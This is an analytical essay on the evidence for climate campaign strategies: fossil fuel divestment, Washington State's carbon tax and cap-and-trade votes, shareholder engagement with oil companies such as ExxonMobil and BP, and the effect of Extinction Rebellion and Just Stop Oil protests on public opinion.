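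They interpret this as a positive radical flank effect, in which a carbon tax looked moderate next to a call to abolish the fossil fuel industry. The campaign's central idea also spread in a more respectable form. In The Conversation, they describe how business publications such as The Economist, Fortune and Bloomberg began to discuss "stranded assets", meaning reserves and equipment that lose their value because the world stops burning the fuel. Investors, insurers and the governor of the Bank of England took up the argument in terms of financial risk. Naomi Klein's 2014 book *This Changes Everything*, which attacked capitalism itself, had much less effect on coverage. Roberts thinks this is because nobody could translate Klein's argument into terms that business would accept.

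The timing fits their interpretation, but other events could also explain the shift. Hurricane Sandy flooded New York in October 2012, and severe weather was one of the issues that moved towards the centre of the debate. Obama won re-election a week later and announced a climate plan the following June. We have no similar debate without a divestment campaign to compare this one with. The financial argument was also older than the campaign. The think tank Carbon Tracker published a report on unburnable carbon in 2011, and McKibben took his figures from it. Divestment campaigners probably made the idea famous, but investors could have picked it up directly from the think tank.

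Four survey experiments published in 2023 found no sign that a change in newspaper coverage changes what readers want from their government. In July 2021, 1,629 Americans read a mock Associated Press article about 1,000 organisations that were considering divestment. In some versions the organisations divested, and in others they decided against it. The researchers also varied how much money divestment would cost and whether the group included businesses and religious organisations or only universities and environmental charities, then asked participants about eight climate policies. They repeated the experiment with 711 people in India and 575 in South Africa, and in a second American study they showed some people a real 350.org video.

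Reading about divestment did not significantly increase support for climate policy in any of the four studies, even when the divestment was costlier and involved a wider range of organisations. The participants had evidently paid attention, since those who read that the organisations had divested were more likely to think that divestment was becoming common.

One article or video is a weak substitute for a years-long campaign, and most people already have firm opinions about climate change. The experiments also tested ordinary citizens, whereas Schifeling and Hoffman's account depends more on investors and regulators. A central banker can start to worry about stranded assets even if public opinion doesn't change. The two results are compatible, but they leave divestment a narrower route to political influence than McKibben described.

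Dordi, Krueger and colleagues (2025), in *Framing divestment*, studied 3,474 news articles from a decade of campus campaigns. They found that university leaders often responded to students' demands for divestment by recasting the issue as one of responsible investing or carbon neutrality. Those policies can be worthwhile, and may cover more than fossil fuels, but they avoid the public condemnation of the industry that was the point of the campaigns.

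Divestment may have had its largest effect on the students themselves. Several founders of the Sunrise Movement, the youth group that made the Green New Deal famous in 2018, started out in campus divestment campaigns. It is hard to estimate how many of them would have become activists anyway, and harder still to estimate how their later campaigns affected emissions. There is no good evidence that divestment itself has reduced emissions, and Cheon considers even its effect on the fossil fuel industry uncertain.

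## Washington State's carbon tax votes and the split among environmentalists

In Washington State, any group that collects enough signatures can put a proposed law, called an initiative, on the ballot. This gives outsiders a way around a legislature that won't act. Climate campaigners used initiatives to try to put a price on carbon, but voters rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018. The legislature passed a cap-and-trade law in 2021, and voters refused to repeal it in 2024. The two failed measures came from rival parts of the climate movement, which disagreed mainly about what to do with the money.

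### A tax that gave the money back

Yoram Bauman, an economist, led Carbon Washington, the small group behind Initiative 732. He wanted the tax to be revenue-neutral, meaning the state would cut other taxes by as much as the carbon tax raised. The sales tax would fall from 6.5 to 5.5 percent, and manufacturers would pay almost no state business tax. Low-income workers would get an extra payment worth a quarter of their federal tax credit.

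Suppose a household buys $20,000 of taxable goods a year and emits 12 tonnes of carbon dioxide from driving and home heating. It would pay $300 under a tax of $25 a tonne and save $200 in sales tax. If it also received a federal credit of $4,000, the state would add $1,000. Many poorer working families would therefore gain, while people with long drives, large houses and no tax credit would tend to lose.

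Economists liked the measure because it would make pollution expensive and other things cheaper. Some on the right, such as the economist Greg Mankiw, also liked the idea because it need not make government bigger. But Washington's conservatives did not rally behind it. In April 2016, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *Climate change regulation starts to take shape in Washington State* that revenue neutrality had provoked opposition on the left without winning noticeable support from conservatives.

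The opposition on the left came from the Alliance for Jobs and Clean Energy, a coalition of environmental, labour and racial justice groups. Its members wanted to spend the revenue on green jobs and poor communities, and believed that spending polled better than tax cuts. Many also objected that Carbon Washington had written the measure without them. Rich Stolz of OneAmerica, a social justice group that works with immigrants, told Fortune (2016) that the measure ignored climate justice. Carbon Tax Center's *The 2016 Washington state carbon tax referendum* quotes KC Golden of Climate Solutions, a local non-profit, who thought promising workers and communities of colour indirect benefits sounded like "trickle-down" economics.

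The two sides also disagreed about whether the tax would be revenue-neutral. Legislative staff calculated that it would cost the state $675 million over four years, according to Eos. The Northwest Progressive Institute (2016), an advocacy group, reported that the state's revenue department had estimated the cost at nearly $1 billion, but Carbon Washington disputed that estimate.

*Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* (Anderson, Marinescu and Shor, 2019), a study of both votes, reports that the Alliance approached Carbon Washington about a compromise, but the talks broke down amid some miscommunication. Washington Conservation Voters, the state Democratic Party and the state's largest labour organisation opposed the measure, and the Sierra Club declined to support it.

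The complaint that Initiative 732 neglected the poor was weaker than it sounded. An economist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in The Conversation that green spending tends to benefit richer households and that few policies would help poor ones more than a tax credit of up to $1,500. The Alliance could answer that it would direct its spending to poor communities. Its simpler objection, as The Nation's *The Carbon Tax on the Ballot in Washington State* put it, was that a tax that returns its revenue cannot pay for clean energy.

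### A fee that spent it

After Initiative 732 lost, the Alliance wrote Initiative 1631, which proposed a "fee" so that the ballot would not contain the word "tax". It would have reserved 70 percent of the revenue for clean air and energy, 25 percent for water and forests, and 5 percent for local communities, with a public board overseeing the spending. The plan kept the environmental, labour and racial justice groups united, and large donors such as the Nature Conservancy, Bill Gates and Michael Bloomberg backed it.

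The carbon fee measure also united the oil industry. The Northwest Public Broadcasting report *Opponents Of Washington Carbon Fee Ballot Measure Break Initiative Fundraising Record* names the Western States Petroleum Association, an oil trade group, as the opposing campaign's sponsor. On its website, the campaign called the fee a $2.3 billion energy tax, which was roughly what the fee would raise in five years. BP alone gave $13.15 million. In *Oil Companies Spent Record Amounts to Successfully Block WA Carbon Fee* (2018), the Union of Concerned Scientists complains that BP did this while saying it supports a carbon tax.

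| | Initiative 732 (2016) | Initiative 1631 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate per tonne | $15 | $15 |
| Increases | To $25 after six months, then 3.5 percent a year up to $100 | $2 a year until the state met its climate goals |
| Yes vote | 40.75 percent | 43.44 percent |
| Spending in favour | $3.2 million | $16.4 million |
| Spending against | $1.4 million | $31.6 million |

The Alliance's measure won a share of the vote less than three points higher than the one many of its members had opposed. It won about 57 percent in King County, which includes Seattle, but The Spokesman-Review's *Voters reject carbon fee in I-1631* reported on election night that it was failing in most of the other 38 counties.

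### Did returning the money win conservatives?

Anderson and colleagues compared the two votes across 6,038 precincts. They scored each precinct from liberal to conservative using its votes on twelve other ballot measures, including ones on gun control and the minimum wage. This score explained 91 percent of the variation among precincts in support for the carbon measures. Two of the twelve measures were about a clean-car subsidy and a tax on oil pipelines, so the score partly reflects the environmental attitudes it is supposed to explain.

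The 91 percent figure also describes only differences between precincts, so it doesn't show why the measures lost overall. Ideology can explain why Seattle and a farming county voted differently even if voters in both places found the tax too expensive. Anderson and colleagues estimate that either measure would have cost the average person $266 a year in higher energy bills. In their model, the average voter disliked that cost and gave almost no weight to the benefits, including the tax cuts in Initiative 732. The estimate relies on comparing precincts with different levels of car commuting and different home sizes, and those precincts may differ in other ways too.

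Initiative 732, which would have returned the revenue, did only about 1.7 points better than Initiative 1631 in the more conservative precincts. If returning the revenue had won over conservatives, the gap should have been much larger. These precincts cast four-tenths of the votes, so the difference lowered Initiative 1631's statewide share by 0.66 points relative to Initiative 732. In the more liberal precincts, Initiative 1631 did about 5.6 points better. The comparison isn't clean, because the oil industry's campaign may have reduced support for Initiative 1631 everywhere, and more people vote in presidential years like 2016. But Initiative 732 needed another nine points statewide, and these results give little reason to think that conservatives would have supplied them.

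The split on the left also did not clearly decide the 2016 vote. Initiative 1631 beat Initiative 732 by 12.5 points in the most liberal tenth of the state. Anderson and colleagues calculate that the same gain in every left-leaning precinct would have brought it to 47.6 percent. Adding back the votes it lost in conservative precincts raises that to about 48.3 percent, still short of a majority.

Polls had made a carbon tax look much more popular than it proved at the ballot box. In a survey on the eve of the 2018 vote, weighted to match the electorate, 67 percent of Americans said they would vote for a measure like Initiative 1631. Respondents in Washington were 20 points less likely to support it than similar people in other states, although they were no less supportive of eleven other environmental policies. Anderson and colleagues attribute this gap to the real campaigns. The 20-point estimate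 is rough, because a national sample of about 2,800 probably included fewer than a hundred people from Washington. It also can't separate the effect of the oil industry's advertising from the caution people feel when a vote is real.

The 2019 version of the study forecast that, outside Washington, a measure like Initiative 1631 would pass only in Vermont, which doesn't allow citizens' initiatives. It would win 49.1 percent in Massachusetts. In the journal version, Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2023) conclude that no other state was liberal enough to pass either policy. Both forecasts assume that people elsewhere would vote like Washington residents with similar politics and backgrounds, after a similar campaign.

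### The legislature's version

In 2021 the legislature's Democratic majority passed the Climate Commitment Act over Republican opposition. They did not need the Republican votes that the federal cap-and-trade bill had failed to get. The law aims to cut the state's emissions to 45 percent below their 1990 level by 2030 and 95 percent below by 2050. It covers companies that emit more than 25,000 tonnes a year, and the state sells most emission permits at auction.

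The law followed the Alliance's approach to spending the money. Pailthorp (2024) reports in *Voters upheld Washington's major climate law. Advocates hope it'll be a blueprint* that more than a third of the revenue must go to communities overburdened by pollution and a tenth to Native American tribes. These shares resulted from a decade of bargaining.

BP, which three years earlier had been the largest donor against a $15 fee, also took part in the bargaining. It received some free permits and financial rewards for refinery efficiency upgrades that its own lobbyist said it needed anyway. Legislators can keep changing a bill to satisfy an opponent until the final vote, but the text of an initiative is fixed once campaigners start collecting signatures.

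### Why voters kept it

Brian Heywood, a hedge fund manager, gave $6.4 million to the campaign for Initiative 2117, which would have repealed the law and banned any future carbon trading in the state. Voters rejected the initiative by 62 percent to 38.

Low costs under the law do not explain this. The Spokesman-Review reported that the 2018 fee would have added about 12 cents to a gallon of petrol at first. At the same ratio of added cost to carbon price, the highest permit price of 2023, $63, would have added about 50 cents. The governor, Jay Inslee, had said the law's effect would be "pennies", but estimates of the actual effect ranged from 20 to 60 cents.

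Opinion may have hardly changed, since a majority voted no in all three elections. A cautious or confused voter could have voted no each time, even though this was a vote against a carbon price in 2016 and 2018 and a vote to keep one in 2024. After the 2018 defeat, Sightline Institute's *I-1631 Didn't Pass, but Neither Do Most of Voters' Tax or Fee Initiatives* (2018) argued that Washington voters usually reject tax and fee initiatives, whatever their subject. Caution can't fully explain the results, though, because voters in 2024 also narrowly approved a measure to protect the use of natural gas.

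The law's defenders credit its spending for its survival. Inslee told Grist that the campaign had focused on what repeal would take away, such as money for transport, schools and fighting fires. By then the auctions had raised more than $2 billion, and young people could ride public transport free. In 2018 the Alliance could only promise such benefits, and the precinct study suggests that voters put little value on promises. Two political scientists, Aseem Prakash and Nives Dolšak, give a similar explanation for the natural gas vote in a Forbes article that Dunne (2024) summarises. They argue that voters like regulation with local benefits but resist it when they expect to bear the cost.

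The ballot's wording probably also helped. State law requires a short statement about an initiative's effect on the budget, and the one for this initiative said repeal would "decrease funding for investments in transportation, clean air" and other programmes. Supporters of repeal, who called these statements "warning labels" (Demkovich, *WA Supreme Court will hear dispute over printing initiative budget effects on ballots*), tried and failed to have them removed. Polls listed in Ballotpedia's *Washington Initiative 2117, Prohibit Carbon Tax Credit Trading and Repeal Carbon Cap-and-Invest* show the effect the statement may have had. In May 2024, 41 percent supported repeal and 31 percent opposed it. In September, after the pollster had added the statement to the question, 30 percent supported repeal and 46 percent opposed it.

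Four months of campaigning also separated those polls, and each covered only about 400 people. But the October poll used the same statement as September's and got almost identical results, so the wording may have mattered more than the advertising. Such statements remain contentious. *Voters will see statement on Washington income tax measure's budget effects* (Cornfield, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the state Supreme Court split 4–4 over the statement for an initiative to repeal an income tax, which left the statement on the ballot.

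In 2024, unlike in 2018, the side defending carbon pricing spent more. BP, Microsoft and Amazon all opposed repeal, and the committees against it spent $22.7 million to the $15.2 million spent by those in favor, although some of the committees were also campaigning on other initiatives. Money alone does not win these votes, since supporters of Initiative 732 outspent their opponents two to one in 2016 and lost badly. Turnout explains even less, because carbon pricing had its worst result in 2016 and its best in 2024, both presidential election years.

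Three votes aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, because the policy, the question and the funders all changed between 2018 and 2024. But they show that voters can choose to keep a carbon price that they might not have approved in the first place. It might not survive a vote in a state where Republicans are stronger.

### The market in 2026

The threat of repeal had roughly halved the price of permits, to about $25, before the 2024 vote. Prices recovered after the vote and peaked at $70 in December 2025, then fell to $39 by September 2026, according to Ford (2026), in *Washington nears final step in joining California-Quebec carbon market*. The auctions have raised just over $5 billion. The effect on emissions is much less clear. Pailthorp reported in December 2024 that useful data might take years to arrive.

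Washington plans to merge its market with the one California and Québec share. Permits there sold for US$32.88 in November 2026, according to the Ministère de l'Environnement's *Results of the November 18, 2026 Québec and California Carbon Markets Auction* (2026). BP has wanted a merger for years, because a larger market should lower its costs. Cheaper permits would also ease pressure on petrol prices, but they could leave the state with less to spend on the programmes that helped save the law. Washington finished changing its rules in September 2026. California and Québec must still change theirs before the markets can merge, which all three governments hope to do in 2027.

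## Shareholder engagement with oil companies

Shareholder engagement means using the votes, resolutions and private meetings that come with owning shares to change a company. The finance researchers who doubted that divestment would work thought investors could do more this way than by selling their shares. According to *Divestment and Engagement* (2024), activists who use engagement doubt that governments will deal with climate change and hope to cut emissions through capital markets. Engagement is mostly an insider strategy, though it can end in a public fight over who runs the company.

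Oil companies are a hard test of shareholder engagement because most of their emissions come from customers burning what they sell. A power company, by contrast, can close its coal plants and still sell electricity.

### From meetings to board seats

Shareholders' gentlest tool is a private meeting, where a fund manager might ask executives to set an emissions target. If they refuse, an investor can file a resolution for all shareholders to vote on. In the United States, most of these resolutions are advisory, so the board can ignore even a majority vote. In 2017, 62 percent of the votes at ExxonMobil backed a request for a report on climate risk. This was an inexpensive request for an oil company to meet, and ExxonMobil published a report the next year.

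Investors can also vote against directors. Directors usually stand unopposed and win almost all the votes, so a director who loses a fifth of the vote is embarrassed but rarely loses the seat. The most forceful option is to nominate rival candidates and campaign for them. Even directors elected this way have a legal duty to the company and its shareholders, not to the climate.

*Climate Risk Engagements* (Derrien, Garel and colleagues, 2025) studied how one very large investor used the milder tools. After an engagement, companies were more likely to adopt a science-based climate target and to disclose climate information. Their emissions also fell, but only those from their own operations and purchased energy, and by too little to be consistent with a net zero target. The 2026 version adds that when a company did nothing, the investor repeated the engagement and voted against directors.

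### Why an owner might accept lower profits

A pension fund that invests across the whole stock market owns shares in oil companies and also in the companies that floods and heatwaves damage. Miazad, a legal scholar, describes investor climate alliances as a way to limit climate-related losses across a whole portfolio.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fund owns 5 percent of every listed company. An oil company gives up a project that would have earned $1 billion, and this prevents $3 billion of climate damage to other listed companies. The fund loses $50 million on its oil shares and gains $150 million on the rest. A shareholder who owns only the oil company has no gain to offset the loss.

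The argument has some weak points. Much of the damage from climate change will fall on people who own no shares, or will come after today's fund managers have retired. If another company drills instead, the fund takes the loss without preventing any of the damage. The manager also has little incentive to act, because a fee of 0.1 percent a year on the $100 million net gain would bring in only an extra $100,000. And every other diversified investor would benefit without doing any of the work.

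### Three seats at Exxon

In December 2020 a new hedge fund called Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02 percent of ExxonMobil, announced that it would nominate four directors to the company's board. Exxon was unusually vulnerable because it had trailed its rivals for years and was about to report a $22 billion loss for 2020. Engine No. 1 argued that Exxon had wasted money on projects that needed high oil prices, had too few directors with energy experience, and had no serious plan for a world that used less oil.

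In May 2021 the investment fund Engine No. 1 won three of the 12 seats on Exxon's board. Its stake was too small to win without other shareholders' votes. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index fund managers, together held about a fifth of Exxon's shares, and each backed some of Engine No. 1's candidates, as did several large public pension funds.

Exxon did change some of its plans. In early 2021 it had promised to spend $3 billion on low-carbon projects by 2025. By December 2024 it planned to spend up to $30 billion between 2025 and 2030, but a year later it cut that to about $20 billion. In January 2022 it also set a goal of net zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, which excludes emissions from the fuel it sells.

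Exxon's production rose from about 3.7 million barrels of oil equivalent a day in 2021 to 4.7 million in 2025, and the company plans to reach 5.5 million by 2030. Part of the increase came from buying another producer, Pioneer, for about $60 billion, which transferred existing wells to Exxon and did not necessarily add to world supply. But Exxon also planned to invest $28–33 billion a year from 2026 to 2030, close to the pre-pandemic plans that Engine No. 1 had criticised.

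Nobody knows what Exxon would have done without the three new directors. Oil prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and a different board might have expanded even faster. Still, investors who voted for the three hoping Exxon would produce less oil were disappointed. Engine No. 1 had mostly promised better returns, which Exxon's shareholders did get, largely because of the oil price.

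### The largest coalition

Climate Action 100+, a coalition of investors, applies the milder tools on a much larger scale. It assigns a small group of members to press each of the world's largest corporate emitters. Hastreiter (2026) reports in *Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?* that the coalition grew from 225 investors managing $26 trillion in 2017 to more than 700 managing $68 trillion in 2023. He calculates that the members' average combined stake in the targeted companies rose from 4 to 19.5 percent.

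The coalition asked each company to make its board responsible for climate risk, to set emissions targets in line with the Paris Agreement and to disclose climate-related information. It did not explicitly ask for actual emissions cuts until 2023.

In the coalition's own scorecard of 164 companies, 80 percent had a long-term emissions target but only 41 percent had a short-term one (Climate Action 100+, 2025). Over the previous three years, 69 percent had cut emissions from their operations and purchased energy. The scorecard has no comparison group, so it can't separate the coalition's effect from the effects of cheaper renewables or new laws.

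Hastreiter, at the London School of Economics, made such a comparison in a difference-in-differences study of targeted companies and other large emitters in the same industries. The coalition picked its first 100 targets mechanically, from one database's estimates of companies' 2015 emissions. These estimates are so uncertain that only 46 of the companies were in the top 100 of a rival database. Which large emitters made the list was therefore partly a matter of luck, which makes those left off it a useful comparison group. In 2018 the coalition added 61 "Plus" companies, which investors chose at their own discretion.

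He found no detectable effect on climate disclosure in annual reports, which he measured with a language model that classifies sentences. He also found none on emissions per unit of physical output, such as a tonne of steel. The emissions estimate was zero, with a margin of error of about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much companies typically differ). This test could have missed a small effect, though probably not a large one.

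Targets did become more ambitious, but mostly at the Plus companies and only for distant dates.

| Target year | First 100 companies | Plus companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| 2035 | No detectable effect | 0.61 |
| 2050 | 0.42 (weak evidence) | 1.16 |

The figures measure, in standard deviations, how much further the targeted companies lowered their planned emissions per unit of output. The investors may have picked companies that were about to set targets anyway. They may also have been good at spotting which companies would listen, which some of them described to Hastreiter as part of the "art of engagement". Hastreiter can't distinguish these two possibilities with his data. Either way, targets for 2050 require almost nothing of today's executives, and the companies that adopted them did not detectably cut their emissions by 2022.

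### Why another study found cuts

Kevin Chuah of the Wharton School and two colleagues found more encouraging results in a 2025 working paper, *Governance & Governments*. According to Hastreiter's summary, targeted companies reduced their emissions intensity, particularly in countries with more climate laws. The effect may also have spread to other companies through shared directors. Climate Action 100+ relies on this research in its *Progress Update 2025* to report that companies under sustained pressure are advancing faster on emissions goals.

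The studies differ in what they measure. Hastreiter objects that Chuah's team divides emissions by a financial figure, which can mislead. For example, a hypothetical oil company that emits 2 million tonnes from its operations and sells 100 million barrels would emit 400 tonnes per million dollars of revenue at $50 a barrel, but only 200 at $100, without any change in its operations. Hastreiter says something like this happened across the oil industry in 2022. In his own main sample, oil and gas companies made up 30 percent of the targeted group and only about 10 percent of the comparison group. With a mix like that, a sharp rise in the oil price could lower the targeted group's emissions per dollar more than the comparison group's, which would make engagement look successful.

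But when he repeated his test using emissions relative to revenue, he still found no significant effect, so the choice of measure alone does not explain the disagreement. He estimated a cut of roughly 7 percent of the targeted companies' average, but this estimate was also imprecise, with a margin of error from a cut of about 20 percent to a small increase. The two studies' results on this measure may therefore conflict less than their conclusions do.

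A targeted power company should be compared with other power companies, because they were cutting emissions anyway as wind and solar got cheaper. Hastreiter argues that Chuah's comparison group faced different obstacles to cutting emissions than the targeted companies did, and that Chuah's paper doesn't examine how the coalition chose its targets.

There is even some confusion over which emissions the Wharton study covers. Hastreiter says it leaves out Scope 3, the emissions of a company's suppliers and customers. Investor Group on Climate Change's *Does Shareholder Engagement Reduce Emissions?*, a podcast description, says engagement reduced Scope 3 along with the rest. For oil companies this is the bulk of the problem. (Neither account comes from a complete outsider. The Investor Group helps to run Climate Action 100+, and Hastreiter's employer supplies the coalition with data.)

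Hastreiter's design is more convincing because it deals directly with how the coalition chose companies and counts the emissions that matter most in each industry. But it has two large gaps. Its main emissions data end in 2022, the year before the coalition explicitly asked for cuts. It also compares 27 targeted oil and gas companies with only 13 untargeted ones, too few to show much about oil companies on their own. Hastreiter told the pensions magazine IPE that the results do not show that collective engagement is ineffective.

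### The retreat

In 2020 BP went further than its rivals by promising to cut its oil and gas production by 40 percent by 2030. It reduced the target to 25 percent in February 2023, then dropped it in February 2025 and raised planned spending on oil and gas to about $10 billion a year. Shell, which was appealing against a Dutch court order to cut its emissions, loosened its 2030 target in March 2024 and scrapped its 2035 target. Both companies had set the kind of targets Climate Action 100+ wanted. The Church of England, a founding member of the coalition, sold its oil and gas shares after BP weakened its target in 2023.

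American politicians were attacking the investors at the same time. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee accused a "climate cartel" of colluding to take over Exxon's board. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their stakes in rival coal companies to hold down production. Competition law forbids rival producers to agree to produce less, because doing so raises prices. But climate campaigners want coal and oil companies to produce less, so investors face the greatest legal risk when they push for the change that would help the climate most.

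Climate Action 100+ lost 71 investors after June 2023, according to the coalition's own count, reported by IPE. Of these, 45 withdrew voluntarily, most of them American, and the rest left through administrative changes such as mergers. ISS's *Climate Action 100+ Trends and Expectations for 2026* lists J.P. Morgan Asset Management, State Street and PIMCO among those that left, and notes that BlackRock moved its membership to an affiliate outside the United States. Politics was one reason for the withdrawals, but CFA Institute's *A New Focus for Investor Climate Commitments* points out that some investors withdrew as the coalition moved from asking for disclosure to demanding emissions cuts. More than 600 members remain, but Volans' *Time To Get Real* (2026) describes a wider retreat in which investment firms have dropped commitments and cut staff.

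In January 2024, Exxon sued two small investors, Arjuna Capital and Follow This, to block a shareholder vote on their resolution calling for faster emissions cuts. They withdrew the resolution, but Exxon continued the lawsuit. A judge dismissed the case that June, after Arjuna promised not to file a similar resolution. CalPERS, California's public pension fund, voted against all of Exxon's directors to protest the lawsuit, but they all won easily.

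Federal rules then moved in the companies' favour. In February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, withdrew 2021 guidance that had made climate resolutions easier to file. It also warned that large investors might face heavier disclosure duties if they used their votes for directors to pressure a company. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly stopped meeting companies while they studied the change. That November the SEC largely stopped ruling on whether a company may leave a resolution off the ballot, according to *The Regulation of Shareholder Democracy* (2026). Investors may now have to go to court if a company rejects their resolution.

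The first of these changes may do little harm to the climate. Matsusaka, Ozbas and colleagues studied the period after the 2021 guidance and found no evidence that easier access to the ballot had reduced emissions.

### Will, power or a financial reason

Investors had more power than they usually used. The Exxon vote showed that large fund managers could replace directors at one of the world's biggest companies. But acting together is harder than their combined holdings suggest. Climate Action 100+ tells its members to make their own voting decisions, so members with a combined 19.5 percent stake may not vote the same way. Hastreiter found no consistent sign that larger combined stakes produced larger effects. Puchniak and Varottil (2025) attribute the difficulty of coordination to "acting in concert" rules. Under these rules, investors who join forces to change a board can face heavy obligations,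 such as having to bid for the whole company.

The speed of the American withdrawals suggests that many members were weakly committed from the start. A large manager risked lawsuits and losing business from Republican states for a benefit that would mostly go to others. Derrien and colleagues found that the backlash reduced climate engagements most in industries where climate issues mattered less to profits.

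At oil companies, shareholders' lack of a financial reason to oppose drilling probably mattered most. Engine No. 1 won when Exxon was losing money and oil looked like a poor investment. After prices rose, the same shareholders had little reason to object to more drilling. At BP, whose shares had lagged behind its rivals', the hedge fund Elliott built a stake of about 5 percent and pressed for higher returns. BP was already retreating from its climate plans, but Elliott was pushing for changes that most shareholders thought would be profitable.

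Altiorem's *Climate change & the engagement gap* summarises a report which argues that persuading companies one at a time fails wherever polluting is profitable. The report proposes that investors set common standards for every company they own and oppose directors who fall short. This would act on the diversified investor's argument, but it would also invite the antitrust complaints that drove so many managers away. Chuah's finding about climate laws suggests another approach. Where a government taxes or restricts emissions, an investor can tell an oil company's executives that cutting emissions will save money.

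## Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil

Extinction Rebellion began in Britain in 2018. Its founders believed that meetings, petitions and marches had failed. In April 2019 its supporters blocked five road junctions in central London for ten days, and police made more than 1,000 arrests. Just Stop Oil, an offshoot that appeared in February 2022, blocked motorways and threw soup at a Van Gogh to demand an end to new British oil and gas projects.

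In 2019, within weeks of the London blockades, Parliament declared a climate emergency and adopted a net zero target. Labour later banned new oil and gas licences, and Just Stop Oil claimed credit for the ban. Researchers have studied the two groups' effect on public opinion unusually closely, but the groups' effect on these decisions is much less certain.

### A theory borrowed from revolutions

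Extinction Rebellion took its strategy partly from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Most aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupying power or win independence. Non-violent campaigns succeeded about 53 percent of the time and violent ones about 26 percent. Chenoweth later pointed out that hardly any government had survived once 3.5 percent of the population joined in.

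Their explanation is that many more people will join a peaceful campaign than an armed one. As the crowds grow, soldiers and officials recognise friends and relatives in them and become reluctant to follow orders. The ruler then loses the ability to govern.

Extinction Rebellion hoped to force the British government to either negotiate or jail large numbers of sympathetic people. Its plan was for so many peaceful protesters to block the capital and accept arrest that the police would run short of cells. The group demanded that the government declare an emergency, cut emissions to net zero by 2025, and let a citizens' assembly of randomly chosen people guide climate policy.

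Critics doubt that lessons from revolutions apply to a democracy. Most of the campaigns Chenoweth and Stephan studied aimed to remove a ruler and could stop once he left, while climate policy needs decades of cooperation from voters and governments of several parties. British police officers were also unlikely to change sides over road blockades. The protests were far too small as well, since 3.5 percent of the British population is about 2.3 million people and even 50,000 protesters would be less than 0.1 percent.

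The most detailed study of the April protests, *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom* (Kenward and Brick, 2024), calls the strategy "apparently anti-democratic", although Kenward took part in the protests. Extinction Rebellion justified it by arguing that governments had broken the social contract by failing on climate change for so long. It could also point to the Gilets Jaunes (yellow vests) in France, who had recently forced an elected government to change some of its policies, though not always peacefully. But earlier research reviewed in the study suggests that people are especially likely to condemn extreme protest when they think a cause is making progress through normal politics.

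### What April 2019 did to opinion

Kenward and Brick followed a panel of British adults through the protests. The polling company Deltapoll surveyed 832 people beforehand, 540 of them during the blockades and 442 some weeks later. The share who had heard of Extinction Rebellion rose from 9 percent before the protests to 48 percent during them and 50 percent in the final survey. Concern about the environment also rose, but only by 0.06 standard deviations during the protests and 0.16 by the final survey. Average support for disruptive protest did not detectably change, although people's views on it moved further apart.

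The rise in concern may have had other causes. It was no larger among people who had learned about Extinction Rebellion than among those who hadn't, and school strikes and a David Attenborough documentary also drew attention to the climate that spring. Better evidence of the protests' effect comes from separate polls that asked people to name the country's three most important issues. The share who named the environment rose from roughly 17 to 27 percent during the protests, and the timing fits the blockades better than it fits any large school strike.

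The second part of the study was an experiment on 1,441 people. It began within hours of the first blockade, so that few participants would have already seen news coverage of it. The researchers randomly assigned them to watch a BBC report, read a Daily Mail article, watch a video made by Extinction Rebellion, or watch an unrelated clip about Shakespeare's house. The table shows how the first three groups' answers differed from those of the Shakespeare group.

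| | BBC report | Daily Mail article | Extinction Rebellion video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about the environment | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Dissatisfaction with government action | No effect | No effect | Small rise |
| Support for disruptive protest | Small rise | No effect | Medium to large rise |
| Intention to take part in activism | No effect | Very small fall | Very small rise |
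| Support for a citizens' assembly | No effect | Small fall | No effect |

The group's own video worked best, but most people learn about a blockade from the news. Even the video raised willingness to join in by only 0.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.6 for support for disruption. This is a serious problem for a strategy that depends on many people taking part.

Extinction Rebellion paid for the research and commissioned companies to collect the data. The study discloses this, Brick was independent of the group, and the data are public. The researchers also registered most of their hypotheses before analysing the data. Nearly half the panel had dropped out by the last survey, which is a more ordinary weakness.

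In *Do protests influence environmental attitudes?*, Kountouris and Williams (2022), who had no such connection to the protests, used a large household survey that was already under way. Interview dates had nothing to do with the blockades, so people interviewed just before and just after should have been similar. The later group was less likely to oppose green policies and behaviour, but also less willing to pay extra for environmentally friendly products. The two groups did not differ in how serious or imminent they thought the crisis was. This method also can't separate the effect of the blockades from that of the school strikes and television documentaries, but the results give no sign that the blockades turned people against climate policy.

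### The motorway blockade and Friends of the Earth

Just Stop Oil was much less popular. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, commissioned three surveys of about 2,000 people each around Just Stop Oil's first large protests in April 2022. By the final survey, 18 percent of respondents supported the protests and 56 percent opposed them. Support for climate policies and for Just Stop Oil's goals had not fallen.

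In November 2022, Just Stop Oil supporters stopped traffic on the M25 by climbing gantries over the motorway for five days. Social Change Lab knew about the plan in advance, so it surveyed 1,741 people on the Friday before and 1,415 of them again afterwards. It wanted to know whether the blockade had helped Friends of the Earth, the group behind the Big Ask.

Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. It rose more among people who had also become more aware of Just Stop Oil, which the researchers interpret as a positive radical flank effect. They later published the result in *Nature Sustainability* as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024). Increased awareness of Just Stop Oil had a slightly negative link with support for climate policies, but it was not statistically significant.

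The surveys had no comparison group, so they can't show that the blockade caused the change. The COP27 climate summit opened the day before the blockade and lasted until the following week. Someone who followed the news closely that fortnight would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and the kind of issue Friends of the Earth works on. The researchers reply that news about the summit should have raised support for climate policies too, yet awareness of Just Stop Oil was linked only to support for Friends of the Earth. That is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out another cause that affects how people feel about charities more than how they feel about taxes.

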